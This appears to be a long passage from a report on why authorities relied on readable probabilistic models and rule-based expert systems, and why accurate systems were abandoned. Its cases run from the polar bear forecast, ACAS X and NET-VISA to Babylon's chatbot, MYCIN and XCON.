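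With most of these products, a radiologist still looks at the image, so the FDA could rely on a person to catch some mistakes. By contrast, IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a clinician interpreting the image. The FDA considered a study of 900 patients at 10 primary care sites, in which the device correctly identified 87.4 percent of people with more than mild disease and 89.5 percent of people without it.

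Utah has applied staged supervision to AI prescribing. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health can prescribe only a short list of topical acne treatments, without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample.

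This arrangement tests the system's decisions instead of its reasoning, and it should catch common mistakes. If the system made a serious error with 1 patient in 100, and physicians recognised every error they saw, they would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one in the first 500 patients. With an error in 1 patient in 1,000, the chance falls to about 39 percent. Someone reading a written rule might find a rare fault before it affected any patient, as the pneumonia researchers did with asthma. Utah limited the possible harm, though, by allowing only mild treatments for a condition that is rarely dangerous.

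## On what grounds did public authorities rely on graphical models?

Public authorities mostly relied on graphical models because of test results, or because other evidence supported the same conclusions. People could read the assumptions in these models, but authorities seldom accepted the models for that reason. This was true of a forecast about polar bears, a collision warning system for aircraft and a detector of possible nuclear tests. A British medical chatbot came into use with little independent evidence.

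### Forecasting the future of polar bears

In 2007, the US Fish and Wildlife Service was deciding whether to list the polar bear as threatened. A listing required finding that the species was likely to be in danger of extinction within the foreseeable future, which the agency set at 45 years. Government scientists built a Bayesian network to help with the decision. *A Bayesian Network Modeling Approach to Forecasting the 21st Century Worldwide Status* (Amstrup, Marcot and Douglas, 2008) describes the network's 38 variables, 44 arrows and 1,667 probabilities.

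The most important inputs describe sea ice, because polar bears hunt seals from it. They include the area of ice, the number of months without ice over shallow water, and the distance from shallow water to the nearest summer ice. The scientists took projections of these from ten climate models. Other inputs cover hunting, pollution, shipping, disease and food. The arrows lead from the inputs to the forecast through intermediate variables that match four of the five legal grounds for listing a species, so officials could see how each kind of threat affected the forecast.

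A reader can follow the forecast for the "divergent" region, which includes the seas north of Alaska and Russia:

1. By mid-century, the climate models predict about two more months a year without ice over shallow water. They also predict that the summer ice will be 234 to 1,359 kilometres further away.
2. Even the smallest of the predicted changes makes "major restriction" the most likely state of the bears' habitat.
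3. A major restriction makes it likely that bears will disappear from the region.
4. The most likely outcome for the population is therefore "extinct", which in this network includes numbers so low that the bears are close to extinction.

The table shows the mid-century forecasts for all four regions, based on the average of the climate models. The last column gives the network's results for the present decade.

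| Region | Extinct | Rare | Smaller | Same or larger | Present decade: "same as now" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal ice | 77% | 12% | 10% | 1% | 44% |
| Divergent | 80% | 13% | 6% | Under 1% | 57% |
| Convergent | 35% | 32% | 29% | 3% | 27% |
| Canadian archipelago | 11% | 21% | 51% | 18% | 29% |

Any reader of the published results could find a weakness in the last column. The network compares each decade with the present, so for the present decade the right answer is "same as now" by definition. Yet the network gives that answer a probability of no more than 57 percent in any of the four regions. It also gives a 7 percent chance that bears are already extinct in the seasonal ice region, where about 7,500 of them lived. These errors are a good reason not to take the percentages literally, though they don't refute the forecast of decline.

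### One expert's judgement

Nearly all of the network's structure and probabilities came from one polar bear specialist, Steven Amstrup, whose knowledge Bruce Marcot helped put into network form. Amstrup and colleagues called the network a "first-generation" model and said other experts needed to revise it. They also wrote that they had tried to open the "black box" by publishing every formula and probability.

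They tested how much the forecast depended on some of these judgements. In one test, they treated every input except sea ice as completely uncertain. Even then, the broad forecast for any region would change only if there were more ice than the most optimistic climate model predicted. That makes mistakes about pollution or shipping less worrying. But the test kept Amstrup's probabilities for how bears respond to losing ice, so it can't show whether another expert would have reached the same forecast.

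The most forceful published criticism was an audit that the State of Alaska originally requested, according to INFORMS, the professional society that published it. In *Polar Bear Population Forecasts*, Armstrong, Kesten Green and Willie Soon (2008) compared two of the government's reports with a list of forecasting principles. According to the government scientists' *Rebuttal of "Polar bear population forecasts"*, the critics claimed that climate models were not valid forecasting tools, that the researchers were not independent of the policy decision, and that the reports were "unscientific and inconsequential to decision makers".

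Many of these complaints would apply to any forecast, readable or not. The complaints that members of the public sent to the agency were often more specific. In U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *United States Fish and Wildlife Service responses to comments on USGS reports* (2008), officials answered more than 100 numbered comments, drawn from about 80,000 submissions on nine scientific reports. Several concerned particular features of the network:

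- **It relied on one expert.** The agency agreed that more experts should contribute, but noted that four scientists who had not helped to build the model had reviewed the report.
- **It treated its inputs as independent.** The agency replied that the inputs were only weakly or moderately correlated and that the scientists had set each one separately. The second point is a fair answer, because a correlation between inputs doesn't affect the forecast once someone has fixed all their values.
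- **It contradicted a simpler model.** The same scientists had also multiplied the present density of bears by the future area of ice. That calculation predicted fewer bears, but not their disappearance from whole regions. The agency replied that the network included more threats and that both models pointed downwards.

Readable structure helped to organise this dispute. Critics could name an assumption, and officials had to defend it or concede the point.

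### How much the forecast counted

When the agency listed the polar bear as threatened in May 2008, it considered only the "general direction and magnitude" of the network's results and did not base its decision on the probabilities. It treated the results as support for other evidence, including field studies of declining bear populations, satellite records of shrinking ice and the climate models.

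Alaska, hunting groups and others sued. A brief published by the Alaska Department of Law (2009) argued that the agency's reliance on the population models was "arbitrary and capricious", the legal test for overturning such a decision. The challengers pointed out that the network was preliminary and was based on one expert's input.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this argument in *In re Polar Bear Endangered Species Act Listing and § 4(d) Rule* (2011). The law required the agency to use the best scientific data available, even if inconclusive, and the challengers had not identified a better model. The agency had also acknowledged the models' weaknesses and limited its reliance on them. The court was deciding whether the agency had acted reasonably, a much easier standard to meet than showing that the forecast was right.

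The appeals court agreed, and Edwards (2013) wrote in *In re Polar Bear Endangered Species Act Listing and Section 4(d) Rule* that the models were "not central" to the decision. Government scientists had complained that the agency gave the models too little weight. They thought the network supported the stronger conclusion that bears in two of the four regions would most likely be extinct within the foreseeable future.

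Openness did matter legally in one respect, because US courts expect an agency to explain a model's assumptions and methods and to defend them if someone challenges the model. Edwards noted that the agency had explained the models and published the full report for comment before deciding. A readable network makes this duty easier to meet, but the courts also accepted the agency's use of climate models, which are far too complex for most people to check.

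Scientists have since revised the network twice. Atwood, Marcot and colleagues (2016), in *Forecasting the relative influence of environmental and anthropogenic stressors on polar bears*, found that the harm from losing ice became more pronounced once the ice-free summer lasted more than four months. The third version, in *Incremental evolution of modeling a prognosis for polar bears*, again predicted a growing probability of decline during this century. The agreement is reassuring, but some scientists worked on more than one version, and nobody can check a forecast for 2050 yet.

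### From written rules to a computed table in the cockpit

Aircraft collision avoidance is a clearer case of an authority accepting a system that people can't read in full. Large passenger aircraft around the world must carry a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. For decades that system has been TCAS II, and engineers wrote its logic by hand.

TCAS II estimates the time until two aircraft are closest by dividing the distance between them by their closing speed. Two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots have 25 seconds left. If the time is below a threshold, which can be as long as 35 seconds at high altitude, and the aircraft will also be too close vertically, the system picks a climb or a descent. The designers added a separate distance threshold because aircraft closing very slowly can be dangerously near each other while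 the estimated time is still long.

People could read the TCAS logic, but it was hard to change. In the 1990s, Nancy Leveson and colleagues wrote out the requirements for TCAS II as diagrams and tables that pilots and engineers could review, and static checks found gaps and inconsistencies in the requirements. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that TCAS greatly reduced the risk of collision, but that its logic was difficult to modify and did not easily accept new kinds of sensor data.

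The US Federal Aviation Administration led development of a replacement, ACAS X. Its engineers specify how aircraft are likely to move and how undesirable each outcome is, and a computer calculates the best advice for every situation, so the engineers don't write rules for when to climb.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a near collision carries a penalty of 1 and an alert carries a penalty of 0.01, because unnecessary alerts disturb pilots and air traffic control.

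| Situation | Chance of a near collision if silent | Chance after "climb" | Cost of silence | Cost of "climb" | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft on similar paths | 3% | 0.5% | 0.030 | 0.005 + 0.01 = 0.015 | Climb |
| Aircraft likely to pass safely | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.005 | 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011 | None |

The computer starts with situations in which the aircraft are about to pass each other and works backwards, one second at a time. At each step it has already calculated the penalty for every situation that could come next. It stores the results in a table indexed by the aircraft's relative height, their climb rates, the time remaining and any advice already given. In flight, the sensors can't locate the other aircraft exactly, so ACAS X averages over the entries for the positions that aircraft could be in.

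The movement model and the penalties are much shorter than this table, and people can inspect and argue about them. Nobody reads the table entry by entry, and one version for unmanned aircraft takes up about two gigabytes. If pilots complain about too many alerts, engineers can raise the penalty for an alert and compute a new table, although they then have to test it again.

### Simulated flights from a Bayesian network

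Mid-air collisions are too rare for engineers to have tested the new collision avoidance system by waiting for accidents. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, put the rate at one per 100 million flight hours, so a jet could expect to fly non-stop for more than 11,000 years before having one. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, add that it is hard to predict where the aircraft will go because sensors are noisy and pilots vary in how they respond.

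The solution was to simulate close encounters, which required a graphical model. Researchers at Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, built Bayesian networks that describe how aircraft behave when they come near each other. According to Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008), earlier encounter models used as few as 1,683 recorded encounters, while the largest used 427,367 from 134 radar sites.

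A test then works as follows:

1. The computer draws the starting conditions from one network. It might first pick an altitude, then speeds that are common at that altitude, and then climb rates that fit both.
2. A second network determines how each aircraft's speed, turning and climbing change from one moment to the next.
3. The computer flies the encounter without a collision avoidance system and records whether the aircraft come dangerously close, usually within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.
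4. It repeats the encounter with the system running, including sensor errors and the pilot's response.
5. After many encounters, researchers calculate the risk ratio:

risk ratio = probability of a near collision with the system ÷ probability without it

As a hypothetical example, if near collisions occurred in 1,000 simulated encounters without the system and 150 with it, the risk ratio would be 0.15. Comparing the ratios for TCAS II and ACAS X shows which system is safer in the simulated encounters.

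The result depends on the accuracy of the encounter model. For example, if a missing arrow made climb rates independent of altitude, the simulation could include manoeuvres that real pilots never fly and too few of the dangerous ones. A radar specialist or pilot can look for such mistakes in the graph, and researchers can compare the simulated flights with radar records. Inspectable structure therefore helped researchers build a credible test, although the system they were testing took its advice from a table that nobody could read through.

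*ACAS X*, an account from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, describes billions of hours of virtual test flights and reports better safety and far fewer nuisance alerts. Test flights on real aircraft, including flights of the unmanned version on a NASA drone, supplemented the simulations.

### What formal verification found

Simulation can miss a rare combination of positions and speeds, so another group of researchers used mathematical proof. Working with the ACAS X development team, they proved conditions under which a piece of advice is safe, assuming that the pilot follows it within a set time and that the other aircraft doesn't manoeuvre. They then compared the table with these conditions and found situations where its advice conflicted with them.

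A conflict can occur even when a collision is unlikely, because the table may allow a small risk to avoid many unnecessary alerts, and its advice can change a few seconds later. Still, the comparison gave the developers specific entries to investigate before the system entered service. It resembles a static check on written rules, but it compares the advice with the physics of flight instead of with other advice, and it didn't require anyone to understand why the table contained a particular number.

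Researchers have also proposed compressing the table into neural networks, because it can be too large for the computers in some aircraft. They developed ways to calculate whether following a network's advice could lead to a near collision, even when sensors make errors or pilots respond slowly. If regulators accept such proofs, they could approve a system that is even harder to read than the table.

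ACAS Xa, the version for large passenger aircraft, has become an international standard, and the Federal Aviation Administration has published the requirements manufacturers must meet to have their equipment approved. These documents permit the new system but don't oblige airlines to replace TCAS II.

### Listening for nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization uses its data centre in Vienna to monitor the world for nuclear explosions. Its seismic stations record vibrations from earthquakes, mining blasts, passing lorries and possibly a nuclear explosion. Software has to work out which detections at different stations came from the same event, and analysts then review the resulting list of events.

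The older software is called Global Association. Qorbani, Ali and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive analysis prospective on implementation of the NET-VISA*, describe a newer Bayesian system intended to reduce the number of events it misses. NET-VISA contains a probability model of the whole process:

- Seismic events happen at some rate in each part of the world, with small ones more common than large ones.
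- Waves from an event reach each station after a time that depends on the distance and the rock in between.
- A station may detect the waves or miss them, depending on the event's size and distance and on the station itself.
- Stations also record false detections that come from no event.

The program searches for the set of events that best explains everything the stations recorded. Suppose one candidate is a moderate earthquake in Iran. Detections at the expected times in Turkey and Kazakhstan make the earthquake more probable, while the lack of a detection at a sensitive station nearby makes it less probable. Unlike the flu network, NET-VISA doesn't have a fixed number of variables, so it has to add, move and remove possible events as it searches.

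In tests against the analysts' lists, NET-VISA missed about 60 percent fewer events than the system then in use. It also found real events that the analysts had overlooked, so their lists were an imperfect standard.

The gain in practice was smaller. Since January 2018, analysts have used NET-VISA after reviewing the main automatic list, as a "scanner" that suggests events they may have missed. *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA* (Ali, Qorbani and colleagues, 2023) found that their bulletin then contained about 4.6 percent more events. The two figures measure different things. Analysts had already been using another scanner to find many of the events that the older software missed, so NET-VISA could add only the rest.

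Ali and colleagues compared three 1,200-day periods, two before the change and one after, to separate the scanner's effect from changes in earthquake activity or the station network. The design is reasonable, but it can't remove those influences completely.

NET-VISA's structure allowed it to include what seismologists know about waves and stations. But the published case for using it rests on how many real events it finds, and a person examines the recordings before adding any event to the bulletin. The organisation has also been cautious about giving it a larger role. A 2023 conference talk, *Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*, described continuing work on the software more than five years after analysts began using the scanner. 2024 accounts of the centre's work still describe NET-VISA as an aid to analysts, with Global Association producing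 the main automatic list.

### Babylon Health's symptom checker

Babylon Health was a British company whose app offered video appointments with doctors and a chatbot that asked about symptoms. The chatbot used a probabilistic graphical model that linked risk factors, diseases and symptoms, much like a larger version of the flu network. HSJ's *Regulator reveals 'concerns' over Babylon's 'chatbot'* reports that thousands of patients used the chatbot, including patients of GP at Hand, a digital National Health Service (NHS) practice.

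Babylon claimed that its chatbot was faster and more accurate than a nurse and a junior doctor at deciding how urgently patients needed care. The claim received wide publicity in 2016, according to IE CGC, a research centre at Spain's IE University. In 2018, the company announced that its AI had scored 81 percent on questions like those in the exam for British general practitioners, compared with an average pass mark of 72 percent.

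The best-documented result came in 2020, when Babylon researchers tested two ways of using the same kind of network on 1,671 written cases. The usual method, which ranks diseases by their probability given the symptoms, was right in 72.5 percent of cases. The new method, which ranks diseases by how many of the symptoms would disappear if each were cured, was right in 77.3 percent. The 44 doctors in the study averaged 71.4 percent.

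The new question only makes sense if the arrows represent causes, so explicit structure improved the answers here. But doctors had written the test cases, which were tidier than a conversation with a worried patient. Babylon's clinical innovation director conceded in Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot* that the company's testing had not yet included clinical trials.

Clinicians outside the company tested the chatbot by typing in symptoms. The most persistent, cancer specialist David Watkins, posted videos of the results online, at first anonymously. According to The Independent, some videos appeared to show the chatbot failing to recognise heart attacks from obvious symptoms. In one widely reported comparison, it suggested a possible heart attack to a man but a panic attack to a woman with the same symptoms.

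Babylon called Watkins a "troll" but admitted that 20 of the examples were "genuine errors". It said Watkins had run about 2,400 tests. These figures don't give a meaningful error rate for patients, because Watkins was deliberately looking for dangerous failures. An error rate also wouldn't reflect that a single missed heart attack matters more than many correct answers about colds.

Babylon's staff could inspect the network's structure, but outsiders such as Watkins could not. They therefore couldn't tell whether the comparison between the man and the woman reflected a wrong probability, a missing arrow or a fault in how the chatbot asked its questions. With a published probability table, they might have settled this in minutes.

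The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency had a limited role. Babylon had registered the checker in the lowest-risk class of medical device, for which manufacturers themselves declare that they meet the requirements. Watkins told Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners, about going public after the agency replied in August 2019 but, in Watkins's view, did too little to protect patients. After meeting Watkins in October 2020, the agency wrote, "Your concerns are all valid and ones that we share."

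The letter did not take the chatbot off the market. Babylon collapsed in 2023 for financial reasons. Its British business went into administration, and eMed bought it.

### Would an unreadable model have been accepted?

In two of the cases, the authorities could probably have relied on an opaque model too. The Vienna analysts check every event that NET-VISA suggests, so they could judge a neural network by the same standard. Aviation authorities accepted a table that nobody reads through, based on simulations and flight tests. They might have been less willing to accept it if an opaque model had generated the simulated traffic, because an error in that traffic could make a dangerous system look safe.

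Babylon could have registered an opaque chatbot in the same way, since the manufacturer made the declaration. Nobody outside the company had to inspect the network, so its readability did not protect patients in this case.

The polar bear network is the hardest to replace with an opaque model. Nobody could measure its accuracy before the decision, so people could judge it only by its assumptions and by whether it agreed with other evidence. With an opaque forecast of extinction, the public would have had much less to question, and the agency would have had much less to support its decision in court. The bear would probably still be on the list, though, because the agency's case rested on the loss of sea ice and the bears' dependence on it.

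## Why were accurate systems left unused or abandoned?

Hospitals and companies mostly gave up on accurate systems for practical reasons that could have stopped any software. The programs took too long to use, nobody wanted to pay for their upkeep, or the people who understood them left. Readable knowledge also added work, because people had to write it down and keep revising it by hand.

### MYCIN against the specialists

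MYCIN was never used on hospital wards, but not because its advice was bad. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared it with doctors on the difficult task of choosing drugs for meningitis before a laboratory had identified the organism.

A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten challenging cases from the records of a county hospital. Five Stanford infectious disease specialists, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident (a doctor still in training) and a medical student each prescribed treatment from written summaries, and MYCIN received the same information. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer program.

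| Prescriber | Judgements of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases acceptable to at least five of the eight judges, out of 10 | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five Stanford specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
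| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The study suggests that MYCIN prescribed about as well as Stanford's specialists. MYCIN beat the highest-rated specialist by only two judgements out of 80, so the study doesn't show that it was better than the best doctors. The judges were hard to please and often disagreed with each other about the right treatment.

In all three cases where a majority of the judges did not accept MYCIN's prescription, it had prescribed penicillin alone, while many of the judges wanted two drugs until the laboratory identified the organism. But prescribing too much also has risks. Across all the cases, the doctors who treated the patients never missed an infection, but they gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough.

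Yu and colleagues used a small sample of ten cases because each judge had to study every case and rate 100 prescriptions, although the team had also tried MYCIN on several hundred other cases. A more important limit is that the test began with a tidy written summary, so it couldn't show whether a busy doctor would have time to give MYCIN the same information.

### An hour at the terminal

MYCIN's builders thought doctors wouldn't have time to use the program. In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, they explain that they could have tested it in a clinic with fairly little extra work, but chose not to because they expected doctors to reject it.

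A doctor consulting MYCIN would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a long series of questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. The team considered linking the machines but lacked the resources, and its shared research computer wasn't reliable enough for hospital work. When that computer was busy, a consultation could take between 30 minutes and an hour.

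Doctors also saw little need for help. Studies had found that they often prescribed antibiotics badly, but most seemed satisfied with their own choices.

The project was also losing two of its medical experts, who were leaving Stanford. Funders were reluctant to pay for more rules, and the computer scientists wanted to start on a better design. Work on MYCIN had stopped by late 1978. Over the next five years, new antibiotics, the third-generation cephalosporins, changed the treatment of several common infections, and MYCIN's drug knowledge quickly became outdated.

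This is the builders' own account, and they were only predicting that doctors would reject MYCIN, since they never offered it to doctors on the wards. ONCOCIN, their chemotherapy program, is better evidence because doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic began using it in May 1981. The team first studied how information moved through the clinic. They then designed ONCOCIN to replace a paper form that doctors already had to fill in, so a session took only five to seven minutes.

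Doctors complained that ONCOCIN interrupted them with extra questions and that they had to justify tiny dose changes, such as those made to suit a different pill size. The team fixed both problems and had the program print a progress note for each visit, which immediately made ONCOCIN more attractive because doctors no longer had to dictate one. None of these changes made its medical advice more accurate. The clinic also needed a data manager to train doctors and keep the records current, and at first the program covered only a small share of patients.

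PUFF, another relative of MYCIN, used the same kind of rules to interpret breathing tests, and a San Francisco hospital used it routinely. It took its measurements from the laboratory's own equipment and drafted a report that a specialist had to write anyway. MYCIN's rules were no harder to read than PUFF's, but MYCIN required much more work from its users.

### Better diagnoses of abdominal pain

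Neither the MYCIN evaluation nor ONCOCIN's early use showed whether patients did better. Tim de Dombal and colleagues at the University of Leeds had stronger evidence for their program, which helped doctors diagnose sudden abdominal pain.

The program was a very simple Bayesian network, with one variable for the disease and an arrow from it to each symptom. A doctor recorded the patient's symptoms on a standard form, and the program calculated the probability of each of seven conditions, including appendicitis. Its tables came from the records of earlier patients, so a reader could look up how often people with appendicitis had a particular kind of pain.

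In a 1972 study of 304 patients, the program's diagnosis was right in 91.8 percent of cases, compared with 79.6 percent for the most senior doctor who saw each patient. When the Leeds team replaced the probabilities calculated from patient records with doctors' own estimates, the program's accuracy fell from about 91 percent to about 82 percent.

In 1986, Adams and colleagues, including de Dombal, published a trial in eight centres with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. They compared a period before the computers arrived with a period when doctors could use them.

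| Measure | Before | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| Correct initial diagnosis | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Burst appendix, among patients with appendicitis | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Serious errors in managing patients | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The rate of operations that found nothing wrong fell by almost half, and deaths fell by 22 percent. Doctors used the program in about three quarters of the cases where they could have. The researchers estimated that using it throughout the National Health Service would save resources worth more than £20 million a year.

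Some hospitals adopted the program, and the US Navy adapted it for submarines, which have no surgeon on board. But it never became a normal part of emergency care.

One reason may be that much of the benefit didn't require a computer. The trial compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, and the program came with the standard form and feedback on doctors' performance. In 1992, Wellwood, Johannessen and Spiegelhalter found that the form accounted for much of the improvement and that the computer's diagnosis added little. A hospital could reasonably have kept the form and done without the program.

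The program was also less accurate with patients in Copenhagen than it had been in Leeds. Symptoms, diseases and the way doctors record them vary from place to place, so a new hospital might have needed to collect its own figures before using it. An opaque model trained on Leeds patients could have had the same problem.

### What happened to the early commercial systems

Companies were freer than hospitals to adopt the systems they liked, but they also abandoned most of their early expert systems. In *Early Expert-Systems*, Gill (1995) followed up by telephone on a large subset of the commercial systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. Most of these fell into disuse between 1987 and 1992, while about a third continued to thrive.

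Gill found that companies hadn't generally dropped the systems because they worked badly or cost too much. The most important causes seemed to be managerial:

- Users did not accept the system.
- The company could not keep the people who had developed it.
- Nobody managed the change from building the system to maintaining it.
- The company's priorities changed.

The first and last of these can end any software project, but losing developers and failing to arrange maintenance are especially damaging when a system's value lies in knowledge that somebody has to keep correcting. The "managerial" causes may therefore include some of the difficulty of maintaining explicit knowledge. The survey also had no comparison group of ordinary programs from the same years, so it is hard to tell whether expert systems were abandoned unusually early.

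*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published accounts of 440 systems in use. Companies tend to publish when a system is new and going well, so a system counted in the survey could have been abandoned a few years later.

Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, give more detail about individual cases. They looked back at eight systems that they and their colleagues at Nokia had begun between 1986 and 1990. The histories are useful because they separate problems with the rules from everything else:

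- **RFT** helped engineers design radio circuits. Collecting rules from experienced designers for a prototype was fairly easy, but keeping those rules up to date was extremely difficult. The graphical interface was still in use more than a decade later, without the automated design.
- **MATIAS** analysed applications for farm loans at a Finnish bank. Most of its knowledge was already in written regulations, so the builders had less need to question experts. They still needed a few thousand rules, which were hard to check and maintain.
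- **DXCON** worked out the equipment for telephone exchanges and configured several hundred deliveries. Some operations took half an hour, but Nokia stopped using it because fixed-line exchanges had become a less important business.
- **NICAD** helped engineers design industrial plants, using rules that calculated the dimensions of each part from those of other parts. A separate company took it over and was still selling a version of it.

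RFT and MATIAS had trouble with their rules, but DXCON would have ended no matter how well its rules worked. NICAD shows that explicit knowledge could last when a company had a reason to maintain it. We can't tell from these accounts how often each problem occurred, because the developers were describing their own work and chose their most influential systems.

Support from managers may also matter less for small systems. Nurminen and colleagues cite a study of 130 expert systems at the chemical company DuPont, most of them very small and built by one person. The study found no link between success and managers' support, perhaps because one enthusiastic employee could keep a small system going alone.

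### Changing half the rules every year

The best-documented example of upkeep is XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure its computers. A typical order had about 90 components, and customers often chose parts that didn't work together or forgot ones they needed. XCON corrected the order and produced diagrams showing where each part should go.

Three attempts to automate this work failed before XCON succeeded. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, attributed the failures partly to ordinary programming methods, which made the programs hard to understand and change. By 1986, XCON was configuring more than 97 percent of orders for Digital's VAX-11 computers, faster and more accurately than before. In 1989, Digital's Virginia Barker and Dennis O'Connor estimated that XCON and several related systems were bringing the company a net return of more than $40 million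 a year.

XCON needed constant work. The version that Digital received from Carnegie Mellon University in 1980 had about 750 rules. Bobrow and colleagues reported that it had grown to about 3,500 by 1986, after more than 50 person-years. Roughly half of the added rules improved how XCON handled existing tasks, and the rest covered new types of computer or new tasks, such as laying out cables.

*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that XCON had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, which is about 12 every working day.

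Few people could maintain expert systems. Polit, a Digital employee, writes in *R1 And Beyond* that the company's first maintenance team took about a year to take over XCON from the university, even with a lot of help. Most of its members were engineers without experience in artificial intelligence, and none knew the language XCON was written in. Digital later trained maintainers with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

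Digital's managers also needed patience to keep XCON. They almost cancelled it three times because people expected an "expert" system to perform like a finished specialist, and the early version kept making mistakes.

By 1987, XCON still performed well but was becoming harder to change, so Digital began rewriting it in a new language called RIME, short for "R1's Implicit Made Explicit" (R1 was XCON's original name). In the old version, developers had often relied on details of how the engine chose between rules to get steps to happen in the right order. In RIME, they had to state each rule's role in solving the problem, such as proposing a next step or ruling one out. Clancey had found the same fault in MYCIN, whose strategy was hidden in the order of its rules' conditions. In both systems, a person could read any single rule but had difficulty predicting the effect of changing it.

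AT&T learned from XCON when it built PROSE, a program for configuring telephone equipment. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) reports that some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as Digital's. New features had to be added to PROSE quickly, because customers can't order a feature that the configurator doesn't include.

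For PROSE, AT&T's developers described the products and their constraints in a language that checked the descriptions for contradictions. Reading the code had a clear benefit, because product experts inspected it with the developers and often corrected misunderstandings directly. The developers found PROSE much easier to maintain, though they offered no measurements. If they were right, the difficulty of keeping up with product changes depended partly on how developers organised the knowledge.

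### Bayesian networks that stayed in the journals

Researchers have published thousands of papers on Bayesian networks for medicine, but there is little sign that clinicians use them. *A Comprehensive Scoping Review of Bayesian Networks in Healthcare* (Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues, 2020) covered 123 papers, selected from 3,810 database search results and published from 2012 to 2018, about networks designed to support medical decisions. Nothing in them suggested that any of the networks was in clinical use.

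The papers often lacked the evidence that a hospital would want before trying a network:

| What a hospital might look for | How many of the 123 papers provided it |
|---|---|
| Evidence of accuracy beyond the original data | 5% |
| A small study of whether the network could change doctors' decisions | 3 papers |
| A trial of its effect in longer-term use | None |
| The complete graph | 53% |
| All the probabilities | 7 papers |

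The last two rows are surprising because the main attraction of a Bayesian network is that people can read it. Anyone checking one of these networks would usually have had to ask its builders for the missing parts.

The difficulty of questioning experts can't explain why most of these networks went unused, because 85 percent of the papers that gave the source of the probabilities had taken at least some of them from data. Kyrimi and colleagues found that questioning experts was slow and prone to error, especially with only one expert. But they also found the networks built from expert knowledge more credible, because it was easier to see that the graph made medical sense.

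In a second review, Kyrimi, Dube and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian networks in healthcare*, searched 116 of the same papers for reasons why hospitals might not adopt a network. They grouped the barriers into six kinds:

- The medical data are poor, incomplete or badly organised.
- Clinicians resist new technology.
- Clinicians don't find the model credible.
- Nobody has shown that it improves care.
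- Its predictions aren't accurate enough.
- Nobody has shown that it works for other groups of patients.

This list mostly reflects the opinions of people who build networks, not reasons given by hospitals that stopped using one. The builders seldom discussed barriers, and even more rarely connected one with a way to overcome it. Still, nearly every item on the list could apply to an opaque model. In 1995, Jeremy Wyatt and Douglas Altman had already asked why doctors quickly forgot so many statistical models for predicting patients' outcomes.

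The two reviews probably underestimate real use. They left out the simplest kind of network, which de Dombal's program used, and companies don't always publish papers about what they sell. Kyrimi and colleagues mention Babylon, the chatbot company, and suggest that a software company's customers may be using MUNIN, the network for nerve and muscle disorders. Even allowing for such cases, the gap between the number of papers and the evidence of use is very large.

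### Which problems came from explicit knowledge?

MYCIN's users would have had to walk just as far to a terminal if the system had used an opaque model instead of rules. The table sorts the main causes by whether replacing explicit knowledge with a learned model would have removed them.

| Cause | Example | Would an opaque learned model avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Entering data takes too long | MYCIN | No |
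| Users see no need for advice | MYCIN | No |
| No evidence that it works elsewhere | Most published Bayesian networks | No |
| The business changes | DXCON | No |
| Experts have to supply the knowledge | PATHFINDER, RFT | Mostly, if there are enough good records |
| People have to update the knowledge by hand | XCON, MATIAS | Partly |

The last two causes come from explicit structure, at least when people write it by hand. A model trained on patient records would not have needed a pathologist to supply thousands of probabilities, as PATHFINDER did. But readable structure doesn't always require this work, since the Leeds program also took its tables from records.

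Updating is less clear-cut, because a learned model also goes out of date and needs new data when the world changes. When Digital announced a new computer, there were no past orders to learn from, but an engineer who knew the product could write rules for it immediately. The same would have been true of a new antibiotic in MYCIN. In both cases, explicit knowledge took a lot of work to maintain partly because it could include facts not yet in any records.

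Maintenance is still necessary, as in Colorado's benefits system. Its cost there covers much more than rewriting rules, but the state must change the program when the law changes, whatever technology it uses.

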